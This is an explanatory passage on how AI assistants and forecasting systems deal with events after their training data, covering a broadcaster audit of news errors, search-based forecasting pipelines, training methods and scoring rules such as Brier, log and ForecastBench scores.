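The astronaut example comes from an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant accuracy problems in 20% of them, with little difference between the four assistants (EBU and BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

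That figure also covers misquotations and other errors, and the audit does not give separate rates for outdated and invented facts. It describes outdated information as one of the most common problems. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same reply. ChatGPT called Olaf Scholz the chancellor of Germany after he had left office. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote and left out the one held a month before the question.

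Two other errors involved old expectations about the future. In May 2025, Gemini and ChatGPT discussed Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page Gemini cited had the correct information. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the errors found in the audit, adds a June 2025 reply from Copilot that the NASA astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February", when they were already back. A forecast based on such a reply would rely on someone else's outdated prediction as if it were current news.

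ChatGPT also invented facts. Asked about bird flu, it told the BBC that people in parts of England, including Shropshire, had to keep poultry indoors. No such order applied in Shropshire at the time, and the BBC article ChatGPT cited did not mention one. In another reply, it linked to a Wikipedia article on the EU's "enlargement goals for 2040", but neither the article nor the policy exists.

Answers about changing facts had significant problems much more often than answers about settled ones. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The current state of a tournament is more like the death toll, because older reports with different figures remain online.

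These results are about a year and a half old, from when ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. In the BBC's own comparison, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in its first round, in December 2024, to 25% in mid-2025. This suggests some progress even by then, though the methods differed slightly. The 2026 results from Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the best chatbots now handle same-day facts well when the question is accurate and the right answer is available to them.

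### Four replies to the same question

A model that doesn't know how an event currently stands does not have to guess. Suppose someone asks on 9 July 2026, with eight teams left, who will win the World Cup, and the model's training ended before the tournament began.

The model could refuse to make a forecast and explain that it has no information about the tournament. This avoids any false statement and tells the user to look elsewhere, but it withholds what the model has learned about how strong the teams are, much of which still applies.

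A model that can search can look up which eight teams are left, and perhaps how others rate their chances. Searching takes longer and costs more, and it helps only if the pages are current. In the broadcasters' audit, Copilot claimed that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, accurately citing a 2023 article. Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. *LLMLagBench* also warns that a model with search may fail to identify that a question depends on recent facts.

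The model could also answer from its old knowledge and give, say, France 15%, Brazil 11% and Norway 2%. The user gets a forecast at once, but some of the probability goes to teams already out. A user who follows the tournament could delete those teams and scale up the rest to total 100%. That would keep France seven and a half times as likely to win as Norway, which is probably too much, because Norway's 2% partly reflected the chance of an early exit and Norway was still in the tournament on 9 July.

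A conditional forecast deals with this better. Suppose that, before the tournament, the model would have given France a 60% chance of reaching the quarter-finals and Norway 20%. Dividing each team's chance of the title by its chance of getting that far gives:

France: 15% ÷ 60% = 25%

Norway: 2% ÷ 20% = 10%

The model can then give France about a 25% chance if it is still in, Norway about 10% if it is still in, and any eliminated team none. France is now only two and a half times as likely to win as Norway. The user has to check which teams are still in, but the premise is visible and checking it takes seconds. The reply also gets long if it covers many teams. The percentages are rough because each one averages over all the opponents a team might have met, and they need not add up to 100% for the eight teams actually left. If the user lists those teams, the model can account for the actual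 opponents.

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer questions about events too recent for them to know. In *LLMLagBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions about events after its last drop in knowledge. Grok-4 declined 77%, Gemma 3 27B declined 46%, and the smaller Gemma 3 4B declined 13%. The benchmark's prompt invited models to say "I don't know", which most users don't do, so refusals may well be rarer in everyday use.

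Assistants that can search almost never refuse to answer questions. In the broadcasters' audit, they declined 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. It found that chatbots did not respond to 31% of its questions in August 2024 but responded to all of them a year later. NewsGuard linked the change to live web search and saw the higher response rate as a reason why false claims about the news had become more common.

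There is much less evidence on conditional forecasts. *LLMLagBench* asked models for only the answer, and most of the broadcasters' questions were about facts, so neither shows how often a model would give a conditional forecast without being asked.

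## How forecasting systems use search

A model with web search can look up whether France is still in the tournament instead of making its forecast conditional on that. One search is rarely enough for a good forecast, so developers build a *forecasting system*, which combines one or more models with search, prompts and averaging. Most current systems follow much the same steps as the one Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They tested it on 914 yes/no questions from five forecasting platforms. Its average Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.208 for the best model without search and 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the platforms' users.

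Three newer systems show what has changed since. The company Cassi AI entered the first in ForecastBench, a benchmark with questions from prediction platforms and public data series. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe it in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that Cassi AI has since refined the system without changing its overall design, and ranks it first among AI systems. The investment firm Bridgewater built the second, the AIA Forecaster, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) examine part by part in *AIA Forecaster*. The third, which Murphy (2026) presents in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, revises a written summary of the evidence after every search.

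### From the question to the evidence

A system starts from the question, some background, the dates and the resolution criteria, which are the rules for what counts as "yes". One question in Halawi and colleagues' dataset asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would achieve liftoff before 1 May 2023. Under the rules, the rocket only had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power, so an explosion minutes later would still have meant "yes". A system that misreads the rules can answer the wrong question even if its search works well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, mentions a bot that lost 80 points on one question because of a unit error. For comparison, the five best bots in the platform's autumn 2025 tournament beat their underlying models by 5 to 11 points per question.

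Next, a model splits the question into smaller ones. For an election, searching for the question itself turns up polls, while sub-questions also lead to articles on campaign finances and the economy. Halawi and colleagues used both kinds of query because the two overlapped little. But sub-questions can contain a false premise. Searching for "How fit is Brazil's squad for the quarter-final?" brings up articles about injuries, which may not mention that Brazil has already lost.

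The system then turns the sub-questions into search queries. In the 2024 design, a model writes all the queries in advance, so it cannot follow up on the results. The AIA Forecaster uses *agentic search*, in which the model reads the results of one query before writing the next. This lets the model recover from a bad first query, but it can also stop searching too early.

The choice of search service may matter less than expected. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, eleven bots in a 2026 tournament ran the same model with different search setups, and their scores differed by no more than chance could explain. Alur and colleagues found that one service consistently beat another, but this was in a backtest, where a service might also score better by returning information from after the forecast date. Using several services looks more promising. In the autumn 2025 survey of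 bot makers, prize winners used an average of 1.75 sources and the others 1.00, though the winners may have been more careful overall.

A search returns far more text than the forecast needs, so the system filters it. Halawi and colleagues had a cheaper model rate each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, which cut the cost of this step by 70%. An article whose important fact comes near the end could fail this test. Their system accepts only articles published between the question's opening and the forecast date. Cassi's also filters for recency. (In a backtest, the date filter also has to prevent leakage.)

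Finally, a model summarises what is left, and the 15 most relevant summaries go to the model that makes the forecast. Summaries can lose the details that matter most for an ongoing event, such as the publication date or the words "is expected to". Otherwise, shortening the text seems to do little harm. In one of Murphy's experiments, the Brier score stayed almost the same, at about 0.12, when each search's results were cut from about 7,600 characters to 800.

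Forecasting systems now read much more than they did in 2024. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system ran three models in parallel, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8.

### From the evidence to a probability

A forecaster with no news can still use the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Murphy calculated base rates for ForecastBench's questions about data series. Share prices were higher on the later date 58% of the time, while a tenfold jump in a country's recorded conflict almost never happened. Using these rates as forecasts gives a Brier score of about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% and about 0.14 for the full system. So base rates alone achieve about two thirds of the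 full system's improvement. Adding them to the full system's prompt made almost no difference, because its searches found better data.

A base rate can mislead if it comes from the wrong kind of event. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Donald Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico in January. In one run, the system started at 50% and dropped to 5% after reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. The forecast rose to 65% when the system found the presidential order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label, and it stayed there for seven more steps. The system lowered it to 28% when submitting its answer, because it considered for the first time that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which can take years to update. Four other runs missed this, and the average of all five was 57%. WorldAtlas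 did not make the change in time.

The model in this example adjusts its probability by judgement. Bayes' rule gives an exact way to make the adjustment, which is to multiply the current odds by how many times as likely the new evidence would be if the answer were "yes" than if it were "no". Murphy tested this by asking a model to rate, from 0 to 10, how typical each batch of search results would be in each case. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored about 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the model's own judgement on the same evidence and 0.136 for forecasts that ignored the evidence.

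Part of the difficulty is that articles are not independent. If ten websites copy one report that justifies odds of 2 to 1 for "yes", multiplying the odds once for each copy gives 1,024 to 1. The best version of the formula counted each batch of evidence at only 35% of its calculated strength.

Keeping a written summary of the current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions worked better. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the summary improved the Brier score on prediction-market questions from about 0.045 to 0.025. These scores are so low partly because the prompt included the market price. With GPT-5.4, the summary made no clear difference, and Murphy does not know why.

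### Combining several forecasts

The same model can give quite different answers to the same question because each run may find different articles. Systems therefore make several forecasts and combine them. The AIA Forecaster makes ten forecasts with separate searches, xAI's entry in ForecastBench averages eight, and Cassi's entry uses two models, o3 and GPT-5.

Suppose three runs give 60%, 70% and 95%. The simple average is 75%. The alternative is to average the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%:

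(0.41 + 0.85 + 2.94) / 3 = 1.40

Log-odds of 1.40 correspond to a probability of about 80%. This is higher than the simple average because averaging log-odds gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%.

Simple averaging improves on the average Brier score of the single runs by the same amount whether or not the event happens. If it happens, the three forecasts score 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0025, which average 0.084, while the combined forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The difference, 0.022, is the variance of the three forecasts, so averaging helps more when the runs disagree more. It doesn't help if all the runs rely on the same outdated page. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

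Log-odds averaging has no such guarantee, though it did slightly better than simple averaging in Murphy's tests. One reason may be that it is less affected by runs that crash and return 50%. If four runs return 95% and one crashes, the simple average is 86% and the log-odds average is 91%.

A model can also read all the forecasts and decide between them. When Alur and colleagues had a model pick the best of ten forecasts or write a new one from them, it did worse than a simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. In their final design, the model lists the points on which the runs disagree and searches for answers. Its forecast replaces the average only if the model is highly confident. This design brought a small gain, but Murphy tried a similar method and found it worse than simple averaging.

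Cassi's system also uses a model to review the reasoning behind its forecasts. On questions from prediction platforms, a model may adjust a forecast that differs a lot from the market price. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) questions how much such systems add to the prices they receive.

### Pushing the forecast away from 50%

Many models hedge, for example by saying 60% when the evidence supports 85%. The AIA Forecaster corrects for this by multiplying the log-odds of the combined forecast by √3, or about 1.73. In the example above, the simple average of 75% has log-odds of 1.10:

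1.10 × 1.73 = 1.90

That converts back to 87%. The log-odds average of 80% would become 92%.

If the event happens, correcting a forecast from 75% to 87% improves its Brier score from 0.06 to 0.02. If the event does not happen, the correction worsens the score from 0.56 to 0.76. The correction improves the average score if events originally forecast at 75% happen more than about 81% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If they happen 75% of the time, the original forecast was already right and the correction makes it overconfident.

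Such underconfidence is to be expected because models hedge and because the runs may have found different evidence. If three people each have their own reason to say 70%, someone who knows all three reasons should often go higher. This reasoning doesn't apply to three runs that have read the same article. The correction also pushes every forecast on the wrong side of 50% further in the wrong direction, so it increases the error caused by a false premise.

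Evidence is mixed on whether current systems need this correction. It helped the AIA Forecaster, and in an analysis of Metaculus bots from the first half of 2025, a similar correction improved Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions. But Halawi and colleagues gained nothing from standard corrections, and neither did Murphy with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cassi AI leaves the step out because it finds that current models are already broadly well calibrated. It is sensible to check a system's own past forecasts first, but even then, a correction that suits those questions may not suit others. Alur and colleagues got only about half the gain when they fitted theirs to a different set of questions.

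### How much each step contributes

Alur and colleagues added or removed parts of their system in a ForecastBench backtest:

| Version of the AIA Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Three queries written in advance | 0.1174 |
| Agentic search, single forecast | 0.1182 |
| Agentic search, average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| The same, with a model resolving disagreements | 0.1125 |
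| Average of ten forecasts, pushed away from 50% | 0.1076 |

Search improved the score by 0.009, averaging by 0.004, and the final correction by 0.006. The complete system also resolves disagreements, but it scored 0.1076 both with and without that step, so it is unclear whether the step still helps once the correction is applied.

Search helped far more in a prospective test than in the backtest, where the gain looks modest. In August 2025, the system forecast live prediction markets without seeing their prices. On the 64 that closed within days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Without search it did worse than always answering 50%, so it was often confidently wrong. The sample is small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be luck. Search probably helped more in the live test because the model's knowledge was more out of date. The backtest's questions date from July 2024, soon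 after the May 2024 cutoff of o3, the model that Alur and colleagues use as their main comparison. The live markets came more than a year after that cutoff.

A market price can provide some of the benefit of search, because it reflects news that traders have already read. On the 76 backtest questions that came from prediction markets, search improved the model's score from 0.116 to 0.085, while giving it the price without search improved the score to 0.103. With both, the model scored 0.075. The price alone, used as the forecast, scored 0.096. Earlier studies that found no benefit from search often gave the model the price, which may have hidden the benefit.

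Halawi and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. Without a model trained for forecasting, the score worsened from 0.179 to 0.186, and without search as well, it worsened to 0.206. Search therefore contributed about three times as much as training.

### Training a model to forecast

For that special training, Halawi and colleagues had models write 73,632 forecasts with reasoning on old questions and kept the 13,253 that were more accurate than the human crowd's but still close to them. They then trained GPT-4 to imitate the 6,000 most recent. Newer work mostly uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In a common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model answers the same question several times, and training strengthens the reasoning behind answers that score above the group's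 average.

The data are questions whose outcomes came after the model's own training ended. Prediction markets do not supply enough of these, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had a model write them from about 248,000 news articles. One question was who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A second model removed questions that the article did not clearly answer and rewrote those that gave the answer away. This left 52,183 of about 745,000 questions. Training on questions that still contained hints made the model a worse forecaster, possibly because it learned to look for the hints.

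The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. The Brier-based part of the reward is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if it is wrong

Rewarding only correctness damages calibration, because the model gets the same reward whether it states 30% or 99% confidence. The Brier reward alone does little to encourage exploration on hard questions. If the model's best answer has a chance c of being right, and the model states that chance honestly, its average reward is c². Finding an answer with a 10% chance instead of a 5% chance therefore raises the reward only from 0.0025 to 0.01. For this reason, Chandak and colleagues combined the two rewards, adding one point for a correct answer. The average reward becomes c + c², and the same improvement raises it from about 0.05 to 0.11.

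The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, has eight billion parameters and is free to download. On questions from May to August 2025, it was competitive with much larger commercial models. The team's summary, *OpenForecaster*, also reports that its long-term forecasts contradicted one another less often overall. They got worse on one check, which measures how close the probabilities for an event and its opposite come to adding up to 100%.

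Other teams have had similar results:

- Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and news headlines until it matched OpenAI's o1.
- Foresight-32B, from the company Lightning Rod Labs, scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions that it had not seen in training. Qwen3-235B, a general model about seven times as large, scored 0.211.
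- The company Mantic, whose work appears in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Its score on Metaculus questions in a backtest rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Gemini 3 Pro. On that scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight 100.

*AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that such training can make open-weight models nearly as good as the best commercial ones but has not yet made any better. Some of the results come from private backtests, which outsiders cannot check.

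Chance makes this kind of training noisy. The right forecast that a die will land on six is 17%, but whenever it does land on six, a forecast of 100% gets a higher reward. The 17% forecast does better only over many questions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) avoided this problem by rewarding a model for matching the current market price instead of the outcome. After training on 512 Polymarket questions, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But that comparison measures agreement with the market, and the training doesn't reward a model for making a better forecast when the market is wrong.

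None of this training supplies current news. OpenForecaster-8B received only articles published at least a month before each question's resolution date. In a knockout tournament, articles that old may predate the first match.

### What goes wrong while an event is under way

A model may not search even when it can. Phan and Nguyen found that models rarely used a tool for looking up the date. Tests during the 2026 World Cup measured how often models searched before football matches. In Murphy's audit of 200 questions, only 76 involved web search results, though for many of the others the system could fetch the data directly. A developer can avoid the problem by running a search before the model sees the question, as the 2024 design does, but some of those searches will be unnecessary.

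Search can also rank old pages above new ones. Halawi and colleagues found that ordering articles by relevance gave better forecasts than ordering them by recency, but their questions stayed open for about 70 days on average, so a week-old article was usually still useful. During a tournament, ranking by relevance may put a long preview of France's chances above a two-line report that France has lost.

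The question can contain old information. Some ForecastBench questions ask whether a share price will be higher than on the forecast date, but quote the price from the day someone wrote the question. Suppose the price was $100 on that day and is $110 on the forecast date. The chance of a further rise is around 50%, but a model that compares the current price with the quoted $100 will give "yes" a probability of almost 100%. Murphy's system looks up the current value for this reason.

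Forecasting bots can mistake a preview of an event for a report of its result. Bot makers in Metaculus's tournaments repeatedly report that their bots took open questions for settled ones and submitted near-certain forecasts. Suppose two runs give a team a 20% chance of winning, while a third misreads a preview as a match report and gives 99.9%. The simple average is 47%. The log-odds average is 80%, and multiplying its log-odds by √3 raises it to 92%. The median would be 20%. Capping every forecast at 98%, as Murphy's system does, would lower the log-odds average from 80% to 59%. Among the winners of the autumn 2025 tournament, bots with such caps tended to score higher.

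Reports of a breaking story often conflict. One site may report that a striker will miss the semi-final, and another that he has trained and will play. A single run may find only one of these reports, and averaging runs that found different ones produces a compromise even if the team has since announced its line-up. Further searching can resolve the conflict, so the AIA Forecaster searches again on points of disagreement. *One Shot Is Not Enough*, an analysis cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, found that letting each run search repeatedly also reduced the share of cases in which a supervising model had to resolve a large gap between forecasts, from 21% to 6%.

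## How to score the forecasts and their calibration

The gains from search, averaging and training often amount to 0.01 or 0.02 in the average Brier score. How much that difference matters depends on what the score rewards and which questions it covers.

### Why a score should reward honest probabilities

If a forecaster's score equals the probability they gave to whatever happened, they can score higher by exaggerating their confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who says so scores 0.72 on average. Saying 5% scores 0.80 on average, and saying 0% scores even higher.

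A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other answer does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If an event has a chance q of happening and the forecaster says p, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast p does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. Nobody knows q, so forecasters do best by stating their own estimate of it.

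Accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%. It is not strictly proper, because 51% and 99% count the same. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, imagine a forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every one that doesn't. This forecaster has perfect accuracy but a Brier score of 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

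### How the log score treats confident mistakes

The *log score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, −ln(p). It is also strictly proper. (Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so on its site higher log scores are better.)

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
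| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident errors. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets almost the same Brier score as a forecast of 1%, but its log score is 2.3 points worse. If a bot has averaged 0.18 on the Brier score and 0.54 on the log score over 99 forecasts, then giving 99.9% to a team that loses worsens its Brier average by about 5% and its log average by about 12%.

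A single forecast of 0% for something that happens makes the average log score infinite, so Metaculus limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

The log score is also sensitive to mistakes in the answer key, and is proper only if the key is right. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool looked up the outcomes of machine-written questions. In their simplified case, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and a share η of the recorded outcomes is wrong. Even a forecaster who knows every true probability then gets a better average log score by never going below 2η / (1 + 2η) or above 100% minus that amount. If 2% of outcomes are wrong, those limits are about 4% and 96%.

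### Calibration without knowledge

Forecasters can match their stated probabilities to observed frequencies, and so be well calibrated, without knowing anything about the individual questions. Take 100 questions, 40 of which come true. Someone who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of

0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24

Suppose another forecaster says 20% on 60 of the questions, of which 12 come true, and 70% on the other 40, of which 28 come true. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they score 0.18, because they separate the likelier events from the less likely ones.

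A formula from weather forecasting, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, apply to AI forecasters, splits the Brier score to show this difference:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To use it, group the forecasts by the probability stated. Say group k contains n of the N forecasts, all stating f, and a share o of its events happen. Overall, a share b of events happen. Then:

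- Reliability is the average of (f − o)² over all forecasts. It measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average of (o − b)². It measures how far the groups differ from the overall rate, and higher is better.
- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
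| 40% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 20% on 60 questions, 70% on 40 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 5% on the same 60, 90% on the same 40 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The last row shows an overconfident forecaster who sorts the questions just as well. These forecasts are badly calibrated, yet they score better than the perfectly calibrated 40%. Replacing every 5% with 20% and every 90% with 70% corrects the calibration and brings the score down to 0.18. Relabelling can't help someone who says 40% every time, because it can't separate questions that all received the same forecast. For the same reason, pushing forecasts away from 50%, as the AIA Forecaster does, can improve reliability but can't add resolution.

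A well-informed forecast can look worse calibrated than an uninformative one. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. Giving everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 100 is elected. Suppose a better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The 10% forecasts look badly calibrated because one of the five front-runners, or 20%, is elected. But the informed forecaster has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score of 0.0085, compared with 0.0099 for giving everyone 1%.

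### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the stated probabilities against how often the events happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points should lie close to the diagonal, but how close depends on the number of questions. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 events a 70% chance, 14 should happen on average, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable, so the plotted point could easily fall between 50% and 90%. With 400 questions, the range narrows to about 65–75%. A 100-question test sorted into ten groups averages only ten questions per group, which is too few to distinguish overconfidence from bad luck.

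Splitting a question into several outcomes does not replace asking more questions, because the outcomes depend on one another. The 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup give 312 probabilities if each forecast covers a home win, a draw and an away win, but these provide much less evidence than 312 separate questions would.

Pooling forecasts on different subjects can also hide errors. If a model is overconfident about elections and underconfident about football, the two errors may cancel and leave a calibration curve that follows the diagonal.

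Many chatbots give only an answer and a confidence figure, such as "home win, 45%". This forecast is incomplete because it omits how the other 55% divides between a draw and an away win. If the away team wins, a forecast of 45% home, 30% draw and 25% away has a summed Brier score of 0.86, while 45% home, 10% draw and 45% away scores 0.52.

Scoring the 45% instead as a yes/no forecast of whether the chosen answer is right would let a model get a nearly perfect score by choosing a very unlikely answer and giving it 0%. The Brier-based part of OpenForecaster-8B's training reward avoids this, because an answer given 0% confidence scores zero.

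### What an outdated premise costs

Suppose four teams remain in a tournament, each with a 25% chance of winning. An informed forecaster gives each of them 25%. Another forecaster, relying on old news, gives each live team 15% and the remaining 40% to teams that are already out. Whichever live team wins, the scores are:

| Forecast | Summed Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on each live team | 0.75 | 1.39 |
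| 15% on each live team, 10% on each of four eliminated teams | 0.83 | 1.90 |
| 15% on each live team, 40% on one eliminated team | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Equal chances for all 48 original entrants | 0.98 | 3.87 |

In both outdated forecasts, the live teams add 0.85² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.79 to the summed Brier score. The eliminated teams add 0.4² = 0.16 if one team has all 40%, but only 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 if four teams share it equally. Because the errors are squared, one large error raises the score more than several small ones with the same total.

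The log score depends only on the probability a forecast gave the winner, not on how it divided the rest among the losers. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note that it is the only proper score with this property. Both outdated forecasts gave the winner 15%, so both score 1.90.

This allows a neat split, because 15% is 60% of 25%:

−ln(0.15) = −ln(0.6) − ln(0.25) = 0.51 + 1.39

Giving 40% to teams that could not win adds 0.51 to the forecaster's log score. The remaining 1.39 equals the informed forecast's score, because the outdated forecast correctly treated the four teams still in contention as equally strong. In general, giving a share w to impossible outcomes adds −ln(1 − w) to the log score, and the rest of the score measures how well the forecast divided probability among the outcomes that were still possible.

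The choice of score also affects how bad outdated knowledge looks. Suppose a forecast gives 40% to a team that has already been eliminated and 15% to the eventual winner. Its Brier score is almost as bad as if it had given all 48 entrants an equal chance. Its log score is far better, because that score depends only on the probability given to the winner, and 15% is much more than the 2% an equal split would give. Both scores are valid, but someone deciding whether to bet on the eliminated team should care about the 40%, and the log score would be the same if that 40% were split into harmless errors of 10% on each of four losing teams.

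### Comparing forecasters on different questions

A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b gets an average Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, so a low score may only mean that the questions were easy. *An IRT forecasting model* also notes that a forecaster's average score depends on which events they chose to forecast, and it proposes estimating expertise and question difficulty together, as some exams do.

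Averaging scores over mixed questions also favours some kinds of knowledge over others. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips scores about 0.10. The second forecaster looks better because the score is lower, though predicting every rare event could be far more useful in practice.

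A *skill score* compares a forecaster with a simple reference:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for matching the reference and negative for doing worse. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six older models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search. On the more recent questions, giving every event the same probability, equal to the share that came true, would have had a Brier score of 0.216. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183, a skill of about 15%. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50% but is a skill of −8%. The reference had a slight advantage, since nobody could have known the exact share beforehand.

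#### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

A base rate doesn't help when two forecasters answered different questions, some of which were harder to predict than others with the same base rate. ForecastBench has this problem because it adds new questions every two weeks and new models join over time. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that it therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For questions about data series, it estimates difficulty by treating each score as a sum:

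score = overall average + forecaster effect + question effect + chance

A question has a high question effect if most forecasters do badly on it, including those who do well on other questions. For prediction-market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due.

Dominus traces how this produces a published number. On 57 market questions from July 2024, superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market price scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Adding back the average difficulty of all market questions, which stood at 0.0769 in August 2026, gives 0.0596. ForecastBench then converts this into its *Brier Index*:

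Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The superforecasters' index is (1 − 0.244) × 100%, or 75.6%. A perfect forecaster would score 100%, and a forecaster who always gives a probability of 50% would score 50%. The index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly.

The square root makes the number easier to read but can give forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper, then corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, the index equals one minus the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards answering 0% or 100%, much like the rule in the die example. ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging scores over hundreds of questions, which makes the distortion very small and leaves the ranking unchanged.

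A bigger problem is that the index can change when the forecasts do not. The superforecasters' market index was 80.3% in April 2026 and 75.6% in August, although Dominus found that their adjusted score had not changed. New questions had raised the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back, so figures from different dates can't be compared. On market questions, forecasters also see a price from ten days earlier. Submitting that price unchanged would have scored about 71%, so 50% is too low a floor for these questions.

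The adjustment still seems much better than none. In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Dominus cites, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score. But a ranking is less certain when forecasters share few questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters shared none, so the comparison between them relied entirely on other models that linked the two sets of questions.

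Scores don't need to be adjusted when all forecasters answer the same questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, points out that subtracting the market's score in that case changes every forecaster's score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

#### Metaculus's peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus builds its scores on the log score. Its *Baseline score* compares a forecast with giving all outcomes an equal chance. On a yes/no question, if p is the probability given to what happened, it is

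100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. The *Peer score* instead compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question:

100 × (ln p − average of ln p for the other forecasters)

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50%, and it happens. Their Peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. These scores always add up to zero, so a hard question doesn't lower everyone's score. But they depend on the competition, so +20 among weak bots may represent less skill than +5 among professionals.

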